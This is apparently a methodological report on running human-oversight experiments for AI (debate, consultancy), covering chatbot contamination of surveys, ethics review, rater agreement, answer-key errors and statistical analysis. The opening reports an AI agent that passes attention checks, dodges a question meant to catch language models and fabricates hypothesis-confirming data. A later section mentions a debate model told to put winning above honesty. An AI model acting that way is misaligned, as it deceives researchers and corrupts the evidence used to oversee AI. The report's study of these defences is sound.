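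A chatbot can also complete a survey with no human involved. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that reads survey pages, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks across 6,000 trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it, which would harm a study more than random noise.

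Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They are right that Westwood didn't test this. But one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study whose answer was "not yet", though two of its authors also work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the study rigorous but considered organised human fraud part of a broader problem. Some apparent bots are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people abroad with little English who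 fill in surveys for money.

Xu and Malkin provide the most useful comparison of platforms. In mid-2025 they gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They flagged participants for suspected AI use if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted into every open-ended answer, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They could not confirm who had used AI, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

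Every participant in that study had an approval rate above 98%, a stricter threshold than either oversight study used. A high approval rate is evidently little protection against AI-written work, perhaps because researchers keep approving it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI-written answers, and 13 of the 44 took no action against the workers.

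### Which countermeasures work

Xu and Malkin tested several defences, with mixed results:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI (Prolific) | Suspected users fell from 4 in 50 to none |
| Blocking copy and paste (MTurk) | 29% of responses were useless or off-topic, and 14% had no keystroke data |
| A multiple-choice comprehension check | 67% of suspected AI users passed, against 91% of others |
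| Timing | Suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6 |
| Asking about AI use at the end | Nobody on Prolific admitted it; 39% on MTurk did |
| Asking "What's the shape of a red ball?" | 80% of suspected AI users mentioned a sphere; 69% of others wrote "round" or "circle" |

Asking people not to use AI is easy and worth doing, although a fall from four people to none could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.12). Blocking copy and paste seems to have backfired. The missing keystroke data suggests that some participants disabled the survey's code, which let them paste freely. Veselovsky and colleagues found that blocking copy and paste, or showing the text as an image, reduced AI use but didn't eliminate it.

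The comprehension result is odd because all the chatbots Xu and Malkin tried answered the comprehension question correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly.

The most common misconception about AI-written answers is that unusually fast completion is a sign of them. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such answers, 28 treated it as one. Xu and Malkin found no evidence that participants who used AI were faster, and if anything they were slower. A two-minute minimum completion time is still useful against careless clicking, but it shouldn't count as a defence against chatbot use.

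Oversight experiments are harder to protect from chatbot use than surveys like this one. Participants often mainly choose between two answers and set a slider, so they can consult a chatbot on a phone without triggering a copy-and-paste detector. Carro and colleagues relied on telling people not to consult chatbots or other sources. Recchia and colleagues ended their first study with a block-pushing puzzle that they had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Such a test stops working once models improve, and current models can probably solve this one. The screen recordings in their second study are a stronger safeguard, although they would also miss a second device.

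### Why unaided judgements are the most vulnerable

Many oversight experiments compare people who have help with people who don't. Suppose unaided people are right with probability *h*, a chatbot is right with probability *m*, and a share *q* of the unaided group secretly copies the chatbot. That group's measured accuracy is then

(1 − *q*)*h* + *qm*

If *h* is 0.55, *m* is 0.90 and *q* is 0.30, the "unaided" group scores 65.5%. A method that raises accuracy from 55% to 70% would then appear to add only 4.5 points. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because the people without help have the most reason to look for it.

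The bias reverses on questions that the chatbot gets wrong, which are the ones that matter most for oversight. If the chatbot gets every question wrong, the same amount of copying lowers unaided accuracy from 55% to 38.5%, which makes the method under test look better than it is. People who consult the same chatbot also make the same mistakes, so a panel's judgments are less independent than they appear.

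Researchers can check whether participants are copying answers from language models by first giving the questions to models themselves. In Carro and colleagues' study, commercial models with no assigned beliefs were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, while people's first answers were right about half the time. If 30% of people had copied a model and the rest had guessed, about 60% of the answers would have been right. Widespread cheating before the first answer therefore seems unlikely, although this comparison can't rule out that people looked things up later.

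### Consent, deception and ethical review

Informed consent means that before people agree to take part in a study, they know what it involves, what data it collects and that they can leave. Researchers don't have to reveal their hypothesis. Xu and Malkin told participants that the study would record their typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses, but described its topic as attitudes to technology and survey participation. The study was about cheating with AI, and people would have behaved differently if they had been told that.

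Consultancy raises the question of deception because the adviser often has to lie. If the instructions explain that the adviser may have to defend a wrong answer, participants have agreed to a game in which lying is allowed. Not telling them who the adviser is goes beyond that agreement. Carro and colleagues sent some participants into a chat room without telling them whether they would be talking to people or language models. The models also used invented personas with demographic details.

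The usual remedy is a debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they withheld and correct anything false. Debriefing matters more when the false claims are about vaccines than when they are about a science fiction story. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o real misinformation about COVID-19 to cite, and told it that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Some judges started with a correct answer and finished with a wrong one. A page of corrections at the end would take almost no effort, but neither their ethics statement nor Carro and colleagues' step-by-step procedure mentions a debriefing. In studies with several sessions, the debriefing should normally wait until the last one, unless feedback is part of the training, as it was at New York University.

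Researchers can easily overlook data protection when their main result is a percentage. Rahman and colleagues asked about income, ethnicity, religion and politics, then used real respondents' profiles to create personas for language-model judges. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity, religion and political opinions. A consent form should cover this reuse, including whether the profiles go to an AI company. Screen recordings and keystroke logs need similar care because they can capture private messages or passwords. Teams should collect only the data they will analyse and decide in advance when to delete it.

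Participants also need protection from false accusations of using AI. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had noticed AI-written answers. Seven of them withheld payment, and 17 rejected submissions. A rejection lowers a worker's approval rate, which can shut them out of later studies. Because detection is so unreliable, Xu and Malkin's policy of paying everyone is fairer, and researchers can still exclude the suspect data.

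At a university, an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) reviews the study plan before recruitment starts and can demand changes or refuse permission. US federal rules require this review for research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, but they usually don't cover privately funded company research. A company may rely instead on its own lawyers, privacy staff and researchers. These reviewers can be thorough, but they work for the organisation that wants the results, and the company doesn't have to publish its standards. Companies and small research groups can also pay an independent board to review their studies.

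Oversight papers vary in how much they disclose about ethics review. Carro and colleagues name the University of Buenos Aires ethics committee. Rahman and colleagues report approval without naming the board, and offer the documents on request. Recchia and colleagues describe information sheets and consent for both studies, but don't name a board in their accounts of the procedures. All three papers include enough detail about pay for readers to work out a judge's hourly rate, but less about what the ethics reviewers asked, so readers can't tell whether anyone questioned the use of an adviser told to lie.

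## Measuring agreement between raters

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, but that figure depends on an answer key. Any careful reader can write the key for questions about a short story, but two experts might write different keys for hard questions in law or medicine. A judge's score would then depend partly on which expert the researchers hired. Training on human ratings has the same problem, because if another rater would have preferred the other answer, the model is partly learning one person's habits.

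Researchers therefore measure how much raters agree. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, notes that most general courses in statistics and experimental design spend little or no time on this, so people from other fields, as well as from machine learning, have to learn it on the job.

### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Hallgren treats each rating as a true score plus an error. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. A reliability of 0.80 means 80% of the variation comes from these differences and 20% from raters' errors. Nobody can observe the true scores, so researchers estimate reliability from what different raters' scores have in common.

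Raters can agree because they all make the same mistake. Suppose they all give higher marks to answers with a confident tone. Their marks will match, so reliability will be high, but confident wrong answers will score well. *Validity* is whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. High reliability doesn't establish validity, but low reliability counts against it, because two raters who disagree about a matter of fact can't both be right.

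### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but it can be high even if neither rater reads the answers. If each labels 10% of answers "flawed" at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

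Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Here are two examples in which a pair of raters labels 100 answers:

| | Flaws fairly common | Flaws rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "flawed" | 10 | 2 |
| Both say "sound" | 80 | 90 |
| Only the first rater says "flawed" | 5 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says "flawed" | 5 | 4 |
| Agreement | 90% | 92% |
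| Chance agreement | 74.5% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.29 |

When flaws are fairly common, each rater flags 15 of 100 answers and passes 85. By chance, they would both flag 0.15 × 0.15 of the answers and both pass 0.85 × 0.85, for a total agreement of 74.5%. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. When flaws are rare, agreement is slightly higher but kappa is less than half as large, because two raters who pass nearly everything would agree on most answers by chance.

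This is the *prevalence effect*, and it can lower kappa even when the raters are just as good. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of flawed answers, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are flawed, they agree 79% of the time and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are flawed, they agree 89% of the time and kappa is 0.33. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the effect with yes-or-no ratings of 60 eyes. The examiners agreed on 53, but nearly all of those were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the data to have about as many shared "no" as shared "yes" ratings raised kappa to 0.77, with agreement still at 88%.

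Some statisticians think this makes kappa misleading. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa's chance correction assumes raters always guess, so two experts who correctly recognise that most answers are sound get little credit for it. An adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 50% for two categories, which gives 0.80 and 0.84 in the examples above.

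Those adjusted figures are too reassuring for oversight. When flaws are rare, the second rater agrees with only two of the first rater's six flags, compared with ten of fifteen when flaws are more common. Because the purpose of oversight is to catch rare flaws, researchers should publish the four counts and the agreement on flagged answers along with kappa.

Cut-offs for an acceptable kappa are conventions, and they differ. Hallgren cites one scale on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but Klaus Krippendorff, who developed another agreement statistic, advises discounting conclusions based on values below 0.67.

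### Statistics for other kinds of data

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who sort every item into unordered categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* is more general:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha works with any number of raters, with categories or numerical scales, and with missing ratings. That suits crowdwork, where each person usually rates only some of the items. On a numerical scale, alpha squares the difference between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Hughes (2021) provides free software, *krippendorffsalpha*, that calculates alpha and its margin of error.

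The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the usual choice for numerical scores. It estimates what Hallgren calls reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) describes six forms, and a paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the form is hard to interpret.

Researchers have to decide whether to count a rater's general strictness as error. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but not in absolute agreement. This matters when different people score different answers and training treats the scores as interchangeable, but not when one person compares two answers, because that person's strictness affects both equally.

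As *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* explains, researchers also have to decide whether the raters are a sample from a larger pool, as crowdworkers usually are, or the only raters of interest. The ICC can describe the reliability of one person's rating or of the average of several people's ratings.

| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
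| Two raters, ordered categories such as low, medium and high | Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Several raters who each skip some items | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation or Krippendorff's alpha |

### What averaging can fix

Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their individual errors. If one rater has reliability *r* and the raters' errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has reliability

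*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average of five raters, each with a reliability of 0.4, therefore has a reliability of 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* reports reliability for three people rating chatbots' medical answers. For overall quality, it was 0.52 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of three. For relevance, it was 0.15 for one rater and only 0.35 for the average.

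Each extra rater improves reliability by less than the one before. In *Better Together*, a study of people scoring reports against US intelligence standards, average reliability was 0.50 with two raters, 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen.

If raters share a bias, the reliability of their averaged ratings overstates how well those ratings measure quality. Suppose 40% of the variation in single ratings comes from the quality of the answers, 20% from a shared liking for confident prose, and 40% from individual quirks. Suppose also that confident prose is unrelated to quality. The measured reliability of one rater is 0.60, because the shared liking counts as agreement. Averaging five raters cuts the variation from quirks to a fifth, which raises measured reliability to 0.60 / 0.68, or 0.88. But quality accounts for only 0.40 / 0.68, or 59%, of the variation in those averages, and a thousand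 raters would raise that only to about 67%.

AISI lists pooling people's ratings, weighted by their confidence, as one possible way to improve training, but pooling does not correct mistakes that the raters share.

### What a faulty answer key costs

Suppose a study uses questions with two possible answers, and the key is wrong at random on a share *e* of them. A judge with true accuracy *a* will have a measured accuracy of

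*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With a 10% error rate, a true accuracy of 84% is measured as 77.2%, and a true accuracy of 74% is measured as 69.2%. A ten-point advantage for debate shrinks to eight points, and detecting it would take nearly twice as many judgements.

Systematic errors in the key can make a good method look harmful, whereas random errors only make it look less useful. For example, if the key repeats a popular misconception, a debate that corrects this misconception in judges will lower their scores.

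Errors in the answer key are especially damaging in studies of how often people catch a model's mistakes. If a model and the key are each right on 95% of two-option questions and their errors are unrelated, the model will be wrong and the key right on 4.75% of questions, and the reverse will happen on another 4.75%. Half of the model's apparent mistakes will then be correct answers, and people who accept those answers will be wrongly scored as missing mistakes.

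### How much experts agree in practice

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built a collection of worked answers for oversight experiments, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. The notes let researchers check whether a judge rejected an answer for the right reason. Much of it covers the same subjects as the team's experiments on checking a model's answers. Agreement between the experts varied widely:

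| What the experts judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program solves the problem | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 84.1% | 0.66 |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 79.9% | 0.58 |
| Sentences in arguments about law (three reviewers) | 80.3% | 0.52 |
| Which of five answers to a medical exam question is right | 60.8% | 0.51 |

Law and the medical exam have almost the same kappa despite a 20-point gap in raw agreement, because two people guessing among five options will rarely match. Agreement was highest for programs, probably because the annotators had to back up their verdicts with test cases.

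Recchia and colleagues marked a sentence about surgery or Lojban as ambiguous if only one of its two reviewers objected to it, and excluded ambiguous sentences when testing models. To check the remaining surgery labels, they asked three more clinicians about 168 sentences on which the original reviewers had agreed. The majority of the new group gave the same label 91.1% of the time. Filtering therefore made the labels more reliable, but it also removed about a fifth of the surgery sentences, which may be the ones where a supervisor most needs help.

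The medical exam questions show how agreement can mislead. The team mainly chose questions that GPT-4 had got wrong according to the official key, and errors in the key would be concentrated among those questions. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer, and the team flagged these as unreliable. The published percentages imply that both clinicians chose the same other answer on about 79 of the 97. The key may have been wrong, or British practice may differ from the American practice behind the exam.

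Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 swayed both clinicians in the same direction, since they could read its answer while choosing their own. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with GPT-4 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and agreed with the answer key more often. The other clinicians hardly changed. The team didn't assign the warning at random, so differences in the later questions may explain the change. Even so, it would be safer to collect experts' answers before showing them a model's.

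Expert-written science questions have similar problems. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, other experts in the same field matched the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding cases where they described their own mistake. The widely used "Diamond" subset keeps only questions that passed this check. Recchia and colleagues cite an estimate that between 74% and 100% of its answers are correct. They think 74% is too pessimistic because one model scored 87.7%, which would be very unlikely if more than 12.3% of the answer key were wrong. But a model can match a wrong answer in the key by making the same mistake as the question writer. Recchia and colleagues had their own experts review 198 Diamond questions and set aside seven because of disagreements with the question writers.

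*Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, fared worse. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked it using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final internal review. It passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only fixed an explanation or a formatting problem, but models' scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected exam. Part of this rise could come from the method, since reviewers who look at models' answers may favour corrections that match those answers.

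Checking every question this way takes a lot of work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes using many models' results to find suspicious questions, such as those that models with higher scores on the rest of the test are no more likely to get right. Experts then check only those questions. On one benchmark, this method found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that later benchmarks often copy old questions along with their mistakes, which is another reason to fix the original.

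When expert raters disagree, someone usually has to decide the label, and readers should know how often that happened. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) labels 237 pieces of AI reasoning about physics. The lead author settled disputes without seeing who had proposed each label. The disputes involved 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 cases where a correct answer rested on faulty reasoning, so one person decided most of the labels in the category that matters most to the study.

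### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Whether a program passes its tests is a question of fact, and most of the disputes above are also about facts. Even there, some disagreement comes from conventions. One Lojban expert objected to 18 of the 48 grammar questions because both options broke a rule. The other expert, like much of the Lojban community, did not treat that rule as binding, so more training wouldn't make either of them more accurate.

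Raters have more room to disagree about whether an answer is helpful or safe. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that Jafari and colleagues give as the usual minimum. Krippendorff's alpha for one of the eight factors was −0.203, worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

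Some of this could be a statistical effect. Hallgren notes that reliability falls when the items are all of similar quality, because there are fewer real differences for raters to agree on, and responses from modern chatbots may well be similar. But this wouldn't explain why some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and another emphasised cultural background. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, but they do show that qualified experts can disagree for considered reasons. If one gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a middling score that reflects neither expert's judgment.

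*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even with diverse raters, training can lose information in this way if developers reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

Raters also contradict themselves, which a difference in values can't easily explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once in two public datasets. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

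Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to contradictory ratings, and they depend on the researchers' interpretation.

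They also found that removing the least consistent raters from one dataset changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend substantially on the choice of raters, but the new ones aren't necessarily better. Filtering for consistency could select strict raters instead of careful ones, since consistent raters tended to give higher harm scores and someone who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent.

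Several simple checks help separate these causes of disagreement. Asking the same person about a few items again reveals noise, because raters whose own answers vary can't be expected to agree with others. Asking raters what they understood by "helpful" can reveal that one meant informative and another meant comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the question won't catch this, since each person may apply their own meaning consistently. If the dispute is about a fact, raters can record their original answers, then look at the evidence and explain their reasoning. If raters still disagree after these checks, the disagreement is probably about values, and hiring more raters would measure it more precisely but not resolve it.

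The right response also depends on what the labels are for. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* suggests that pairs of nearly equal answers can be acceptable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions because a test's labels count as the truth. For either use, researchers should keep every rater's answer, since they can't recover the disagreement from the majority verdict alone.

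In its research questions about human error, AISI assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know. This is reasonable for code and for most questions in debate experiments. But the psychiatrists disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, and developers can't use an agreement statistic to decide which approach is right. They have to choose one and defend it.

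## Analysing human judgements statistically

Once researchers have an answer key they trust, they can score each verdict as right or wrong, compare conditions, and assess whether luck could explain any difference. The usual measure is the *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions were the same. By convention, a result counts as significant when *p* is below 0.05. The simplest formulas assume that judgements are independent, which is rarely true here because people judge more than once and many people judge the same questions.

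### How many judgements a comparison needs

At New York University, judges were right 84% of the time after human debate and 74% after human consultancy. Suppose this gap is real and another team wants an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of independent judgements the team needs in each condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.327 / 0.01, or about 256.

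Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Even if the sessions were independent, a study of that size would have only about 46% power to detect a real ten-point gap. Small studies also exaggerate effects, because only large gaps count as significant. Here a gap has to reach about ten points, so if debate's true advantage were five points, every significant result in its favour would be at least about twice the true size.

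Studies of how often people catch a model's mistakes can need many questions, because only the model's wrong answers count towards the catch rate. Detecting an improvement in that rate from 20% to 40% takes about 78 wrong answers per condition. If the model is right 95% of the time, collecting them takes nearly 1,600 ordinary questions per condition.

A power calculation is useful only if the assumed effect size is realistic. Carro and colleagues calculated a minimum of 200 participants by assuming a conventional "medium" effect in a test of whether the protocol's effect depends on people's prior beliefs. In a simple comparison of two conditions with accuracy near 50%, a medium effect is a gap of about 25 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from a debate. Their final sample was 507 people across five conditions, but detecting a nine-point gap between two of those conditions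 would take roughly 490 people in each.

### Judges who answer more than once

If each judge gives ten verdicts, the tenth adds less information than the first, because a good judge tends to be right on all of them. The *design effect* is the factor by which this inflates the required sample:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of verdicts per judge and *ρ* is the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge. If average accuracy is 80%, a correlation of 0.1 means that judges' long-run accuracies typically differ from the average by about 13 percentage points. With ten verdicts per judge, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the required number of judgements from 256 to about 487.

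| Verdicts per judge | Equivalent independent verdicts | Judges needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 49 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 31 |

At this correlation, one judge's verdicts count for at most ten independent verdicts, however many the judge gives. A panel of 19 judges working in a single condition could therefore supply the equivalent of at most 190 independent verdicts, too few to detect the ten-point gap reliably.

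This penalty applies when each judge works in only one condition. If every judge works in both, a good judge raises both averages, so differences between judges cancel out when the conditions are compared. The requirement then falls to about 231 judgements per condition, assuming debate helps every judge about equally. The New York University judges worked in both conditions, which may be why allowing for differences between them barely changed the *p*-value.

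### Questions cluster judgements too

When two people judge the same question, its difficulty, its wording and any mistake in the answer key affect both of their results. If they read the same transcript, its arguments also affect both.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,000 final answers from 106 people, but on only 48 questions. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.29 between people and 0.85 between questions on the log-odds scale, which is explained below. By a rough calculation, the choice of questions contributed more than four times as much uncertainty to the overall average as the choice of people. Adding a hundred questions would have reduced this uncertainty much more than adding a hundred people.

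When two groups answer the same questions, the choice of questions has less effect on the comparison between them, because a hard question is hard for both. It still matters a great deal for any claim about questions outside the study.

The spread of individual scores can suggest whether people deferred to the AI. If people independently had a 73% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would give their scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. The ten people who never saw an AI answer had a standard deviation of 12 points, so they differed in skill. Those who saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 points, which is less than luck should produce. This would be expected if most of them followed GPT-4 and were therefore right and wrong on the same questions.

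Some kinds of clustering can be handled without an elaborate model. Carro and colleagues had judges who talked to each other in chat rooms, so they used the room rather than the person as the unit of randomisation in their test. They added up the net change in right answers within each room, then randomly flipped the signs of these totals many times to see how often chance would produce an overall change as large as the real one.

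### A model with a term for each source

When judges and questions both repeat, the standard tool is a mixed-effects logistic model. For judge *i* on question *j*, a simple version is

logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*D*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) | The log-odds of a right verdict, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]: 0 for 50%, 1.05 for 74%, 1.66 for 84% |
| *β*₀ | The log-odds for an average judge on an average question in consultancy |
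| *β*₁*D*ᵢⱼ | The effect of debate, where *D* is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy |
| *u*ᵢ | How much better or worse than average this judge is |
| *v*ⱼ | How much easier or harder than average this question is |

The software estimates *β*₀ and *β*₁, the *fixed effects*, as single numbers. It treats *u* and *v*, the *random effects*, as draws from a larger population of judges and questions, and mainly estimates how widely they vary. This lets researchers extend their conclusions beyond the judges and questions in the study.

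If an average judge is right 74% of the time in consultancy and 84% in debate, then *β*₀ is 1.05 and *β*₁ is 0.61. For a stronger judge with *u* = 0.5, the same *β*₁ raises accuracy from 82% to 90%. The gap shrinks from ten points to about seven because there is less room for improvement, so researchers should convert their coefficients back into percentages.

The model above assumes that debate helps every judge by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Adding a *random slope* removes that assumption by giving each judge a separate debate effect. Leaving out the random slope can make a result look too certain.

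The second study by Recchia and colleagues seems to contain an example. They tested in two ways whether GPT-4's research suggestions affected how far people moved towards the right answer. Both used the log-odds of people's stated probabilities and found that people with suggestions improved slightly less. The difference was 0.17 in the first analysis and 0.16 in the second, but the *p*-values were 0.09 and 0.010.

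The first was a t-test that used one number per person, their improvement, so it allowed for people improving by different amounts. The second was a mixed model that gave each person their own overall level but assumed that everyone in a group improved equally. Its standard error was 0.060, whereas the spread of individual improvements implies one of about 0.094. The t-test is the better guide to what would happen with new people, and it gives little evidence that the suggestions did harm.

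### When the planned model doesn't run

Each term added to a statistical model requires more data. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four questions from a pool of 192, so each question had about four answers. The full models included random effects for people and questions, along with the topic and scores on two reasoning tests.

Two of the seven regressions failed to converge, meaning the software did not reach a stable estimate. Two more were *singular*, which usually means that the software estimated some source of variation as zero. Four answers per person may be too few to reveal differences in ability, so a singular fit doesn't show that people were equally able.

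The team also ran simplified models that dropped the random effects and the extra variables and treated all answers as independent. Where both versions produced an estimate, they mostly agreed, which gives some reassurance about the models that never converged. For example, for the prediction that people would follow the AI model less when it was wrong, the effect was 0.59 (*p* = 0.02) in the simplified model and 0.60 (*p* = 0.03) in the full one.

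A better fallback would have been to drop the reasoning scores first, since they predicted nothing, and the random effects only as a last resort. For their second study, the researchers preregistered the conditions under which they would switch to a simpler model, so nobody could suspect them of trying several models and keeping the one with the most favourable results.

A statistical model can run without errors and still be misinterpreted. The simplified model of accuracy has a term for time (before or after talking to GPT-3.5), a term for seeing arguments on both sides, and an *interaction*, which measures whether people who saw the arguments improved by a different amount from those who didn't. With the usual coding, the arguments term on its own describes only how the two groups differed at the start. The interaction tests the prediction that seeing arguments would increase the improvement.

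The published coefficient for that prediction is −0.12 (*p* = 0.43), but this number matches the difference between the groups at the start. The reported accuracies imply that people who saw arguments improved by about 20 points and the others by about 13. That would make the interaction roughly +0.3, with a *p*-value of around 0.15 if the answers were independent. The result still isn't significant, but it looks more promising for debate than the published coefficient.

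### A gain in one condition and none in the other

After talking to the model, people who had not seen arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's own 75% (*p* = 0.003). People who had seen arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly below 75% (*p* = 0.37). This doesn't show that the arguments closed the gap, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other is very little evidence that the groups differ. The difference between the groups is four points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +10, which includes zero.

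The main result of Carro and colleagues invites the same mistake. Accuracy rose significantly after debate and didn't rise after consultancy, and their first finding carries the title "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not". For human judges, they report a direct test between two debate conditions but none between debate and consultancy. Their published counts are enough for a rough one:

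| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 41.3% | 51.25% | −10 (−25 to +5) |
| Right at the end | 57.6% | 48.75% | +9 (−6 to +24) |
| Change | +16.3 | −2.5 | +19 (+2 to +36) |

The difference in score changes is barely statistically significant, before any correction for multiple tests, and the difference in final scores is not significant. The two rows give different results because the debate group started ten points behind, which accounts for about half of the 19-point difference in changes.

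Whether the starting gap should count depends on where it came from. Some of it may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. If everyone simply guessed both times, a group that got 41% right the first time would average 50% the second time, appearing to gain nine points without any real improvement. The real judges weren't guessing afresh each time, but many were unsure. Across all the study's human judges, first answers were right about 48% of the time on average, so a group at 41% had probably been somewhat unlucky.

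The consultancy and debate groups came from separate experiments, and they also differed in ways that repeating the experiments would not remove. In the consultancy group, 60% of people held the correct general belief about the topic, compared with 51% in the debate group.

A reasonable compromise is to compare people who gave the same kind of first answer:

| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
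|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

If both groups had started with the same mix of right and wrong answers, debate would have finished about 12 points ahead, with an interval from −1 to +26. This is probably the fairest single estimate from these data. It favours debate, but not conclusively, because the interval includes zero.

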